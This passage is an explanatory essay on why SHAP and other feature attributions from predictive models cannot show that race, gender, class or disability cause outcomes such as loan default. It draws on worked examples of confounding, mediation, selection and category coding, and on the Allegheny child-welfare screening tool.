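# Causal claims about race, gender, class and disability drawn from explainable AI

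## Feature attributions, causal models and social categories

Explainable AI methods describe how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Feature attribution, a widely used kind, gives each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. The inputs may include income or payment history, but also social categories such as race, gender, class, caste or disability. Readers can easily mistake a category's number for a finding about the people in it, which can make a racist, sexist, classist or ableist belief look like a statistical result.

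Suppose a bank fits a model to its past loans to predict which borrowers will default. An analyst uses an attribution method to chart the model's inputs in order of importance. Payment history comes first, race second and disability fourth. A manager looks at the chart and concludes that being Black or disabled makes people default.

The bank is fictional, but published research contains a similar example. *Racial Disparities in Debt Collection* (2019) modelled the rate of debt-collection judgments across neighbourhoods and charted the fifteen most important predictors. It reported that using a flexible model, if anything, highlighted the importance of race for predicting judgments. It also warned against interpreting these correlations causally. A reader who remembers the chart but forgets the warning could make the bank manager's mistake of treating a predictor as a cause.

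### Three questions about one chart

Attribution methods address only what the model uses to make its predictions. Readers may also take the bank's chart to show what is associated with default in the bank's records, or what causes people to default.

An input can receive a low feature attribution even when it is strongly correlated with the outcome in the records. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, showed this with 10,000 simulated records. One input affected the outcome through an intermediate variable and had a correlation of 0.92 with it, where 1 is the maximum. Vowels fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and computed attributions for all eight inputs. The strongly correlated input came out as unimportant because other inputs already carried the information it would have added. The only input with a notable attribution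 was a consequence of the outcome. So a low rank for disability in a bank's attribution chart would not show that disabled and non-disabled borrowers default equally often.

Feature attributions are even further from answering causal questions about the world. The documentation for SHAP, the most widely used software for these attributions, includes an article on the problem, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, in which Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers who do or do not renew a subscription. In the fitted model, customers who report more bugs have a higher predicted chance of renewal, although reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and running into one lowers it. People who need the product use it heavily, report its bugs and renew anyway. This pattern is useful for forecasting revenue, and readers can tell that it isn't causal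 because it would imply that engineers should add bugs. In the same simulation, advertising also seems to raise renewals but has no effect, and this error is harder to notice because the claim is plausible. Errors about race and disability are more like the advertising error, because a reader who already thinks poorly of a group will find nothing odd in a chart that seems to confirm that view.

### What the number measures

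A predictive model is a rule that estimates an outcome from a set of inputs. The rule is fitted to past records by adjusting it until its estimates come close to the recorded outcomes, using any pattern that helps, whatever its cause. A feature attribution divides one of those estimates among the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes this from causal analysis, which concerns what would happen if someone altered an input from outside. According to the survey, most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference set of cases, and researchers rarely state the assumptions needed to interpret the results as causal.

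SHAP computes Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the prediction is what they divide. Let N be the set of all M inputs, let S be any group of inputs that leaves out input j, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The Shapley value of input j is then

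φⱼ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{j} of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The bracket on the right is the change in the output when j joins the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j. With two inputs there are only two orderings, and the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

In a made-up example, the average predicted risk of default is 10 percent. For one borrower, the predicted risk is 14 percent when the model has only race, 20 percent when it has only income, and 22 percent when it has both. Race adds 4 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3 points. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 9. The two values add up to 12 points, the difference between this borrower's predicted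 risk and the average.

Every term in the formula is an output of the model, and none refers to why the borrower did or did not repay. The formula also does not specify how to compute an output when race is "unknown". The rule for doing so, called the value function, can change the answer.

*Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), which applied SHAP to a model much like the bank's, correctly interprets individual SHAP values. A value of 0.1 means that this person's value for the feature raised the predicted probability of default by 0.1 relative to the mean prediction. To rank features, the paper averages the absolute size of these values over many people, which drops the plus or minus sign. If the bank's analyst did the same, the chart does not show whether the model predicts a higher or lower probability of default for Black borrowers, and the manager supplied the direction.

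### Causal graphs

Answering the question about the world requires assumptions that a table of records does not contain. Researchers often draw these assumptions as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. An arrow from "neighbourhood" to "distance to a bank branch" represents the assumption that where people live affects how far they must travel to a bank. The definitions that follow are standard, and Carey and Wu (2022) collect them in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* for readers who work on discrimination.

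A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them associated even if neither affects the other. For example, older people more often have a disability, and age also affects how people borrow, so disability and loan default could be correlated only because of age.

A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. If employers turn down applicants of a certain race, and the lost wages make a loan harder to repay, income is a mediator between race and default. The part of an effect that runs through mediators is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect.

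A collider is a variable that two others both affect. Loan approval is a collider if it depends on an applicant's savings and the lender also demands more of disabled applicants. Disabled borrowers will then tend to have larger savings than other borrowers, even if disability and savings are unrelated among applicants. The bank can record defaults only for people who received loans, so its default records contain this distortion before anyone fits a model.

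An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside. For example, borrowers who pay a low interest rate, such as 8 percent, may default less often because underwriters reserve low rates for people they already consider safe. P(default | rate = 8%) is the probability of default among those borrowers, while P(default | do(rate = 8%)) is what the probability would be if the bank charged everybody 8 percent. In the graph, the intervention deletes every arrow that points into the interest rate, because the underwriters' judgment no longer sets it. An ordinary predictive model estimates observational probabilities like the first one.

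An interest rate can also act as a proxy, which is an input that carries information about a social category without naming it, as a postcode can for race. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) examined a credit model that did not have income as an input, and looked at high earners who defaulted although the model had marked them as safe. The interest rate lowered their predicted risk the most, with an average SHAP value of −0.355, against −0.092 for the next feature, the ratio of debt to income. The median rate was 14.49 percent for high earners who defaulted and 15.31 percent for low earners who defaulted. Underwriters had already given high earners lower rates because they expected them to be safer, and through those rates income still affected the model's predictions.

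Attributions and causal estimates can differ widely when a category affects an outcome through mediators. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) compared the two for mortgage denials in real US data. SHAP assigned race 0.8 percentage points, while the causal analysis estimated a direct effect of 1.9 points and an indirect effect of 6.1 points through mediators such as credit score and debt-to-income ratio. When those mediators are among the model's inputs, their SHAP values absorb the indirect effect. The causal estimates depend on assumptions too, so they are an imperfect benchmark, but the gap is large, and a reader relying on SHAP alone could conclude that race hardly matters. Lenders decide whether to deny a mortgage, so an effect of race on denial is a fact about how lending works, not about applicants' character.

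### What kind of thing a social category is

Labelling a node "race" in a graph does not specify what the node stands for. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues note in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) that scholars widely regard race, gender and disability as social constructs, categories whose existence or meaning depends on social norms, institutions and treatment. They distinguish two kinds of social construction. A category is causally constructed when how people classify its members shapes what those members are typically like. It is constitutively constructed when membership itself consists largely in social facts, much as being a tenant consists in having a landlord.

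*Gender and Race* (Haslanger 2000) gives a constitutive account of both categories. On this account, a woman is someone who is systematically subordinate in some respect (economic, legal or other) and is marked out for that treatment by observed or imagined bodily features presumed to be evidence of a female role in reproduction. A man is someone who is systematically privileged and is marked out by features presumed to be evidence of a male role. A group is "racialized" when its members are subordinate or privileged and are marked out by bodily features presumed to show ancestry in a certain region. Italians, Germans and the Irish once met this description in the United States and, in Haslanger's view, no longer do. Haslanger offers the definitions as tools for studying injustice, not as a report of ordinary usage, and accepts that a female person who suffered no subordination would not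 count as a woman.

A category such as race can be socially constructed and still be real, and classifying people by it has effects whether or not it has a biological basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* entry gives the example that a person whom society classes as Black is likely to have more trouble hailing a cab in New York. But social construction complicates the causal graph. If a person's neighbourhood or education partly makes up their race, it is unclear what it would mean to change race and nothing else, and philosophers dispute whether race can then appear as a cause in such a graph.

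Readers confuse each of the main categories with a related bodily or biological one. Sex concerns anatomy and reproduction, while gender, in the slogan Haslanger starts from, is "the social meaning of sex". An employer who passes over young women because they might have children is acting on that social meaning, but a data column of Fs and Ms does not separate sex from gender.

Impairment and disability form a similar pair. An impairment is a characteristic of a body or mind. On the social model, disability is the exclusion that society adds to the impairment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry traces the British form of this model to a 1976 statement by the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation. The medical model attributes the disadvantage to the impairment itself. Suppose a wheelchair user loses a job when the firm moves to an office without a lift,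 and then misses loan payments. The bank's records show a disabled person in default, and the two models explain the default differently. Critics reply that the social model plays down impairments that are disadvantages in their own right. Others doubt that impairment is purely biological. For instance, below-average height may count as an impairment more readily than above-average height because builders design for people of average size.

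Race is most often confused with ancestry. A person's genealogical ancestors are everyone in their family tree, while their genetic ancestors are the small subset whose DNA they carry. In the US National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023), an expert committee called race a socially constructed designation and told researchers not to use it as a proxy for genetic variation. Labels such as "European ancestry" depend on how far back one looks. The committee points out that people in Europe today trace much of their genetic ancestry to central Asia and the Middle East only 8,000 years ago, and to Africa further back.

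Some philosophers hold other views of race. Sceptics such as Naomi Zack argue that the word could only refer to discrete biological groups and that, since no such groups exist, there are no races. Population naturalists think that populations which have bred partly in isolation might count as races, though without sharp boundaries or any trait that all and only their members share. Chike Jeffers accepts that race is a construct but argues that it involves more than hierarchy, since racial groups also have cultures that could outlast racism. Despite these disagreements, the encyclopedia's survey reports a consensus among philosophers and scientists against the older idea of inherited racial essences that explain behaviour. The manager who thinks that some inborn quality of Black borrowers makes them default is relying on something like that older idea, and the chart is not evidence for it.

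### Where a biased belief can enter

Four steps separate the borrowers from the manager's conclusion: coding, fitting, attributing and reading. Coding means deciding how to record people under a category. A column headed "disability" might hold a diagnosis, a benefit claim or the borrower's own answer, and the heading does not show whether a number concerns borrowers' bodies or the barriers they face. A bank has the same reasons to be careful as geneticists do. The National Academies committee advised geneticists to measure relevant environmental factors directly instead of using population labels as stand-ins, and not to attribute unexplained variance to racial differences.

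A fitted model can give a social category weight that belongs to a variable missing from the data. If a bank never recorded family wealth, and wealth differs by race, then race will help predict loan default because it carries some of the missing information about wealth.

The attribution method can also be wrong about the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review of the field, notes that an explanation can make a model seem to depend on race when it actually depends on a correlated input such as age.

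At the reading step, a person turns the number into a claim. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for lay users, found that some participants assumed feature attributions were causal. One, working with a health example, took the chart as a guide to which factors to target. This shows that some people read attributions causally, but not how common it is. Tešić and Hahn (2022) have since studied how another kind of explanation affects lay people's causal beliefs, in experiments with 364 participants. Specialists can make the same mistake, and *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024) proposes checking interpretations of medical models for inaccurate causal language and asking which social structures may have produced a result. At the bank, that would mean finding out who set the interest rates and who refused the borrowers work before drawing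 any conclusion about the borrowers.

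## How a social category becomes a column of data

A feature attribution describes a column of data. A column headed "race" or "disability" holds labels that someone chose and assigned to people by some method. *Theory In, Theory Out* (Radford and Joseph, 2020), a guide to using social theory in machine learning, calls the match between a concept and its measurement "always imperfect". For social categories, two columns with the same heading can hold different values for the same person, and an attribution for one column may not apply to the other.

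### Race

A borrower with one Black and one white parent might tick "white" on the bank's form, while a loan officer who meets them writes down "Black" and a hospital records them as "other". Any of these labels could end up in a column headed "race". *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways of measuring race, adapted from the sociologist Wendy Roth, and the research topics each suits.

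| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Topics it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people identify | Voting, social networks, attitudes |
| Self-classification | A form with fixed options, such as a census | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race | An interviewer's judgment, from appearance alone or after a conversation | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice |
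| Reflected race | A question about what race most people take the person to be | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair and facial features | Discrimination, socioeconomic gaps |

The choice between self-classified and observed race matters because racism depends heavily on how other people see someone. If loan officers treat applicants worse when they look Black, the officers' own judgments of race will track that treatment better than the applicants' self-classification. The right measure of observed race also depends on the study. Judgments from appearance alone suit a study of racial profiling in the street, while judgments that also draw on accent or surname suit a study of hiring or housing. Hanna and colleagues warn that a poorly matched measure can understate racial disparities. A low attribution for self-classified race would therefore be weak evidence that officers'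 perceptions of race played no part.

None of these measures records genetic ancestry, so an attribution for self-classified race in a medical model is not a finding about patients' genes.

Official records are harder to interpret because the people who use them often don't know which method produced the labels. In a well-known case, ProPublica journalists found that COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The racial labels in that analysis came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, point out that the debate that followed examined the program closely but largely ignored how the sheriff's office had classified people. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the office had done this, he did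 not know.

Police forces elsewhere rely on people's own answers, other state records or an officer's impression. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told Hanna and colleagues that a person's recorded race can differ between records even within a single jurisdiction. If officers assigned the labels, the column may be good evidence of how officials saw the people they dealt with, but it is weaker evidence of how those people identify or how employers and landlords see them.

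Benthall and Haynes argue that a racial label records how someone classified a person at a particular time and place, so it is a mistake to treat the label as "ground truth" about that person. They recommend storing each label with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances.

The available labels also change. The 1890 US census had a category for people with "one-fourth black blood". By 1930 the census classed anyone with any known African ancestry as "Negro". In 1960 it began asking people to identify their own race instead of having interviewers do it, and since 2000 respondents have been able to choose more than one race. A family could move between categories over these years without any change in its ancestry. People can also change category by moving to another country, as when a Latin American of European ancestry becomes "Hispanic" in the United States, an example given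 by Benthall and Haynes. Doh and colleagues object in *Position* that machine-learning researchers apply US racial categories in places where they fit badly, particularly Europe, and that rigid categories erase the experiences of mixed-race people.

A person's circumstances may affect the label. Benthall and Haynes cite a study by Saperstein and Penner which found that Americans' racial classification shifted after events such as going to prison or receiving welfare. Critics attribute that result to measurement error, but other researchers have found that Hungarians of mixed descent are more likely to identify as Roma when they are in economic hardship. If the effect is real and a bank recorded race after borrowers had fallen into debt, race would help to predict default in the bank's records partly because the debt had affected the label.

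Benthall and Haynes argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce existing inequality, while one that uses racial labels reinforces categories that rank people. They propose replacing racial labels with segregated groups that an algorithm finds from data on appearance, class and national origin. Hanna and colleagues reply that race still has power as a social category, so measuring something else does not address the problem. They add that groups found from housing patterns may be a poor guide to policing or employment, and that people will probably interpret them as races anyway. A reader of an attribution chart might likewise draw the same conclusion from a bar labelled "segregation group 3" as from one labelled "Black".

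### Sex and gender

Many datasets have a column for sex and none for gender. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, note that a sex column will probably capture effects of gender too, and that gender may be the actual cause of an influence attributed to sex. Of the 45 highly cited articles they reviewed on predicting cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19, 33 used sex as an input, so the problem could affect a lot of research.

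Suppose a model predicts which patients with chest pain will receive a diagnosis of heart disease. The sex column could carry information about hormones, smoking habits and how seriously doctors take women's descriptions of pain. The attribution for sex combines all of this in one number. A reader who takes "sex" to mean biology will interpret the whole number as a biological effect, including any part that came from how doctors judge women's pain.

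In the bank's data, an F in the sex column may be associated with lower pay or with years out of work to care for children. Renaming the column "gender" would make this easier to see, but it wouldn't change the column's values or the attributions computed from them.

### Class

Datasets rarely have a column for class. Analysts instead use income, education, postcode or receipt of public benefits, each of which measures something narrower than class.

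Income data usually cover a single year or month and miss savings and family wealth. Benthall and Haynes emphasise that much of class is inherited, as parents pass on money and useful social connections. Two borrowers on the same salary can be in very different positions if only one has parents who could cover a missed payment. Education data record a qualification that a person may have earned decades ago, and degrees are much rarer among people in their seventies than among people in their thirties.

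A postcode mainly describes a person's neighbours. In a segregated city it also correlates with race, so an attribution for postcode could reflect class, race or something about the place itself, such as the distance to the nearest employer. Benefit receipt depends on a programme's rules and on who applies. Two equally poor families will have different values in that column if one claims a benefit and the other doesn't know it exists.

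If the bank's model uses all four columns, its chart could show four modest bars, none labelled "class". A reader could conclude that class hardly matters to the model, even if the four columns together account for most of its predictions. Race usually has its own label on a chart, and that label alone can make race look more important than class.

### Two models of disability

Under the medical model of disability, a diagnosis seems to record disability directly, but under the social model a dataset would also need information about barriers such as stairs, inflexible working hours or a lack of transport.

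Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg, Alharbi and colleagues (2023), in *Definition drives design*, describe two people whom models of disability classify differently. One has a diagnosis of chronic pain but, with the right medication and support, faces few limits in daily life. The other has severe arthritis and struggles wherever they need to move around a lot, but lacks a diagnosis that meets the official definition. A column of qualifying diagnoses would mark only the person with chronic pain as disabled, while a column from a questionnaire about difficulty with everyday activities might mark only the person with arthritis.

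If the bank's column contains only diagnoses, an attribution for that column cannot show whether borrowers defaulted because of their conditions or because of barriers the bank never recorded, such as an insurer's refusal to cover equipment they needed.

Newman-Griffis and colleagues also discuss a relational model, in which disability is a political identity and something people experience through their relationships with others. Under this model, a record of home care is evidence that a person has access to support, rather than evidence of a condition, as it is under the medical model. If a person has no such record, the service may have excluded them.

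In practice the medical model usually prevails. Newman-Griffis and colleagues note that institutions have found the social model difficult to turn into measurements and often fall back on the medical definitions already built into their procedures. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, reviewed 76 publications and identified algorithmic systems' uncritical adoption of the medical model as a harm in itself.

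Asking people directly doesn't remove the problem. Wang and colleagues quote a person who had to name their type of disability on a form that did not offer depression, anxiety disorder or panic disorder. The person could continue only by stating that they had no disability, so they would appear in the resulting column as non-disabled.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected child abuse and neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have used a predictive model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, according to the county's data website, Allegheny County Analytics. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the tool condenses hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a single risk score, which reflects how likely the children in a report are to experience adverse outcomes related to child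 welfare in the following months. Staff make the decision, but guidelines strongly encourage them to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

The data come from 21 sources, including child protective services, the county jail and publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the tool uses records of public benefits and of Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which are strongly correlated with disability. SSI is a federal payment for people with little money who are disabled, blind or at least 65 years old. For a working-age parent, the SSI column therefore combines poverty and disability with whether the parent applied and an official approved the application.

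If an attribution method showed that receiving SSI raised a family's score, that would not establish that disabled parents are a danger to their children. The increase could instead reflect the effects of poverty, or families who deal with public agencies might meet more people who could report them. The outcome data would not separate these explanations. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes a research dataset of about 80,000 calls to the hotline between 2008 and 2016, in which one measure of future harm is whether someone refers the child again. A second referral means that someone made another report, not necessarily that the child was harmed. A model could predict new referrals accurately and still reveal little about how well disabled people look after their children.

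Critics of tools that predict child maltreatment have raised concerns about both poverty and disability. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes the concern that these tools may disadvantage poor families and communities of colour because governments hold more data on them. In Allegheny, for example, a family that pays privately for therapy would not appear in the records of publicly funded treatment. *AI Mismatches* (2025) reports that the records are often sparse and contain some errors. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research criticising the use of combined risk scores for a whole household, which can make a family "risky by association", and of fixed variables that record past involvement with public benefits or the criminal legal system.

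In October 2022 the Pittsburgh lawyer Robin Frank filed a disability complaint with the US Justice Department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. In another case, described in an Associated Press story carried by Youth Today, authorities removed a disabled couple's eight-month-old daughter after she arrived at a hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished. The parents and their lawyer believe the tool may have flagged them because of their disabilities, but the story doesn't establish that it did.

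The tool's developers argue that such data may be justifiable because they make predictions more accurate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* contrasts this with Gerchick and colleagues' view that the choice of data embeds values other people might contest. Accuracy also does not show why a column is predictive, since an SSI column can improve predictions whether the cause is impairment, poverty or closer attention from officials. In an AP story carried by Beaver County Radio, the developers said their work was transparent and they made their models public. The county obtained an ethical analysis before introducing the tool and an independent evaluation afterwards.

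In January 2023 the AP reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether the county's use of an algorithm discriminated against disabled people or other protected groups. In the version of the story published by the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023), a county spokesman said his agency had not heard from the department. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (July 2025) mentions the reported scrutiny but gives no outcome. According to the county's website, the tool has been in use since 2016.

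These questions still arise when a tool leaves a category out, as the county's newer tool for allocating housing support, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, shows. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) reports that the tool replaces interview answers with records of service use, including health care and jail. The tool excludes race but includes neighbourhood data. An attribution chart for it would have no bar for race, but several of the other bars could contain information about race.

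### Merging categories and grouping ages

After the labels are collected, an analyst still has to decide how to encode them for a model. Analysts often merge small racial groups into a category called "other" and group ages into ranges. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tests how much such routine choices affect SHAP values.

The researchers used two datasets for Virginia in 2018 from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. One has 46,144 people and eight inputs for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. The other has 25,524 people and sixteen inputs for predicting whether a person has public health insurance. Race began as four categories: White, Black, Asian and Other. The researchers then regrouped people in six ways, four with two categories and two with three.

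In one set of tests, Hwang and colleagues trained a model on the original data, kept it fixed and changed only the coding used for the explanation. When they put White and Black people in one category and everybody else in another, the importance of race fell sharply in both datasets, and close to zero in the insurance data. Yet at least 98 percent of the explanations still added up to the model's original yes-or-no prediction, so a reader checking them against the predictions would rarely have noticed a problem. The researchers suspect that being White is a strong signal on its own, and that merging White people with another group weakens it.

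Merging racial categories can hide a difference between groups. Suppose half of the bank's borrowers are White and half are Black, and race is the model's only input. The model predicts a 10 percent risk of default for White borrowers and 20 percent for Black borrowers. The average prediction is 15 percent, so race has an attribution of −5 points for each White borrower and +5 points for each Black borrower. If the analyst puts both groups under one code and refits the model, it predicts 15 percent for everyone and race gets an attribution of zero, although the two groups' default rates in the bank's records have not changed.

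Something similar happened with age. For one person in the income data, exact age was the most important input. The researchers then divided the range of ages into 12 equal intervals and replaced each person's age with the median for their interval. Age fell to fifth in importance, even though the model was the same. There was a similar drop for a 22-year-old in the insurance data. The researchers' explanation is that 22 stands out as a low age, but no longer does once it is grouped into a range.

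In other tests Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each coding, as an analyst normally would. Age became more important on average as they divided it into more ranges. With five or ten ranges, its rank moved by as many as 20 places for some people. The ranking had more than 20 places because each category of an input such as occupation had its own column. They also recoded race as one group versus everyone else, for each group in turn, and the average SHAP value of race fell every time. When they separated only Asian people from the rest, race was the top input for far fewer people than under the original four categories, but its average SHAP value for those people was higher.

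When each category has its own column, a chart that lists the columns separately also splits the contribution of race into pieces. A White applicant can receive one attribution for being White and another for not being Black. Hwang and colleagues add these attributions together before they compare codings, but someone reading an ordinary chart may look only at the longest bar.

An analyst could choose a coding to hide the role of race, or could arrive at the same coding innocently because a group was too small or a standard form offered only certain boxes. Either way, a SHAP value near zero for race may show only that the coding merged the groups for which the model makes different predictions.

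## How omitted causes and mediators shift weight onto or away from a category

Even a carefully coded column can receive a misleading attribution, because a model fits all its columns together. The weight on race or disability depends on which other columns the analyst included and how the things all these columns measure are related in the world.

A typical predictive model estimates the average outcome among people who have the same inputs:

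m(x) ≈ E[Y | X₁ = x₁, …, Xₚ = xₚ]

Here Y is the outcome, X₁ to Xₚ are the inputs, and E[Y | …] is the average of Y among people who share the listed input values. If Y is a yes-or-no outcome such as default, this average is a probability. In a simple regression, the coefficient for race is the difference in the average outcome between two racial groups when every other input is the same, so it can change whenever someone adds or removes an input. Vowels argues that this follows from the mathematics of regression rather than from any one algorithm, so it also affects random forests and neural networks.

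### An omitted cause

Suppose an insurer wants to predict lung damage, Y, measured in points. The only cause is dust from working in foundries, and each decade of exposure adds two points, so Y = 2U, where U is exposure in decades. Hearing loss doesn't affect the lungs. But foundry noise damages hearing, so people with hearing loss (group A) have on average worked in foundries half a decade longer than other people.

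If the insurer has no work histories, the model can only compare the two groups:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = 2 × 0.5 = 1.0

Group A, the people with hearing loss, gets a coefficient of 1.0. If the two groups are the same size, the SHAP value for hearing loss is +0.5 for each person who has it and −0.5 for everyone else. A reader could conclude that deaf people are frail by nature, and the insurer might charge them more. If the insurer adds exposure (U) to the model, the coefficient for group A falls to zero, because people with equal exposure have equal damage whether or not they can hear well.

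Adding a rough measure of U only partly solves the problem. Suppose workers report their own exposure, and their errors vary as much as true exposure does within each group. The best linear prediction then gives group A a coefficient of 0.5, half the original. Del Giudice (2024) argues more generally in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* that some variables contribute more to prediction merely because they contain less measurement error. A tick-box for hearing loss may well be more accurate than a worker's recall of dust exposure over thirty years.

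In the customer simulation by Dillon and colleagues, sales staff gave larger discounts to customers who seemed to need the product less, but the model's data had no column for need. The model therefore associated discounts with fewer renewals, although discounts slightly increased renewals.

A misleading weight can also appear when the real causes are all in the data. Advertising had no effect on renewals, but the company's spending on it depended on how much customers used the product and how recently they had upgraded, and both of these did affect renewals. The researchers used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and penalises complexity, and the fitted model relied on advertising because it summarised several causes in one column. Race could get a large weight in a bank's model in the same way if it summarised differences in wealth, neighbourhood and treatment by employers,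 even if the bank had a column for each of these.

Dillon and colleagues corrected the advertising result with double machine learning. This method predicts advertising from its possible causes, predicts renewal from the same variables, and then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are related. Using it, they found no evidence that advertising affected renewal. When they applied it to discounts, they still got a large negative effect, because the method can adjust only for measured confounders.

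### A mediator

Suppose a bank predicts Y, the number of payments a borrower misses, and each spell of unemployment leads to three missed payments. If M is the number of spells, then Y = 3M. Employers often turn down applicants from racial group A, so its members average 0.4 more spells than other borrowers and miss an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 more payments.

A model whose only input is race gives group A a coefficient of 1.2. When the bank adds unemployment, the coefficient drops to zero, because borrowers with the same number of unemployment spells miss the same number of payments. The zero means only that race adds nothing to the prediction once unemployment is known. Employers' treatment of group A still accounts for all 1.2 extra missed payments.

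In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) use the chain X → M → Y to separate two meanings of "unimportant". Once M is known, X adds no information about Y, but changing X would still change Y.

In less extreme cases, only part of the weight shifts to the mediator. Dillon and colleagues simulated sales calls that raised renewals both directly and by leading to other interactions with the customer. When the model included both calls and interactions, SHAP understated the effect of the calls because it attributed most of that effect to the interactions. Leaving interactions out of the model brought the estimate closer to the true effect.

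The weight an input receives also depends on the kind of Shapley value used. In a simulation in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), one input, G, was related to the outcome partly through another, D. G accounted for 0.11 of the variation in the outcome under the version that treats inputs as unrelated, 0.25 under a version that allows for their dependence, and 0.48 under one that also takes their order into account. The total across all inputs was 0.88 in each version.

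The insurer and the bank would both see group A's large coefficient disappear when they add one column. For the insurer, this corrects a mistake, because foundry work is what causes hearing loss. But the bank would be hiding the result of discrimination, because membership of group A leads to unemployment through employers' decisions.

Dillon and colleagues advise analysts who want a feature's full effect to leave out columns that are consequences of it and keep columns that are confounders. When analysts can't tell which a column is, keeping it is generally safer, because omitting a confounder tends to produce effects that do not exist, while controlling for too much tends to hide or split real ones. That makes sense for a company deciding what to spend on advertising. When the feature is a social category, I think the advice protects against only one of two serious errors, because analysts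 who keep the column are less likely to blame a group for other people's actions but more likely to overlook those actions.

### Selection

Many datasets contain only people who were arrested, hospitalised or hired. If the decision to arrest, admit or hire them depended on their group, the records can show a difference that does not exist in the population.

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, catch the same illness. In each group, 200 cases are severe, and 40 of those people die. Nobody dies of a mild case, so the death rate is 4 percent in both groups. The local hospital admits everyone with a severe case. It also admits 600 people with mild cases from group B but only 200 from group A, whose members more often lack insurance or have doctors who dismiss their symptoms.

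The hospital's records then show 40 deaths among 800 patients from group B (5 percent) and 40 among 400 from group A (10 percent). A model fitted to these records will give group A five extra percentage points of risk, and a reader might conclude that people in group A are biologically weaker. Adding severity to the model would remove the gap, but only if the hospital had recorded severity accurately.

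Selection can also make a group look better than it is. If a firm demands more of women when hiring, the women it hires may outperform the men, just as the disabled borrowers in the earlier loan example had larger savings. The direction of the effect is hard to predict for arrests. If police arrest members of one group on weaker evidence, a smaller share of those arrested will be guilty, but the same policing can also lead to more new arrests, which models of reoffending often count.

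Choosing inputs can have the same effect as choosing people. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in this simulation. Yet when a model uses both C and G to predict diabetes, a large breakfast gets a negative Shapley value, as if it protected against the disease. This is because glucose is a collider: a high reading after a large breakfast is weaker evidence of diabetes than the same reading after a small one.

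In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, high body mass index was a real risk factor for diabetes and was associated with it when considered alone. Its Shapley values became negative after they added two measures of blood sugar that each depended on both body mass index and diabetes. They also generated 3,000 random linear systems and compared one input's coefficient before and after adding a second input. The coefficient usually changed a lot when the second input acted mainly as a collider.

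A bank could produce this pattern by including past fraud reviews in its model. If staff open a review when an account shows signs of trouble or when the customer is an immigrant, then immigrants under review will have fewer signs of trouble on average than other customers under review. Including past reviews could then make immigrants look safer than they are, or hide a real difference in how often they fall behind on payments.

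### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiology papers often describe the participants in Table 1 and list the coefficients from a single regression in Table 2. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) warn that readers tend to interpret all these coefficients the same way, usually as each variable's total effect.

Their main example is a study of how HIV infection affects the risk of a stroke over ten years. The researchers adjust for age and smoking, which in this example affect both the chance of infection and the chance of a stroke. Age also affects smoking. Even if the model is correct, its three coefficients mean different things:

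- The coefficient for HIV represents its total effect on stroke.
- The coefficient for smoking leaves out any effect that smoking has by making HIV infection more likely.
- The coefficient for age leaves out any effect that runs through smoking or HIV.

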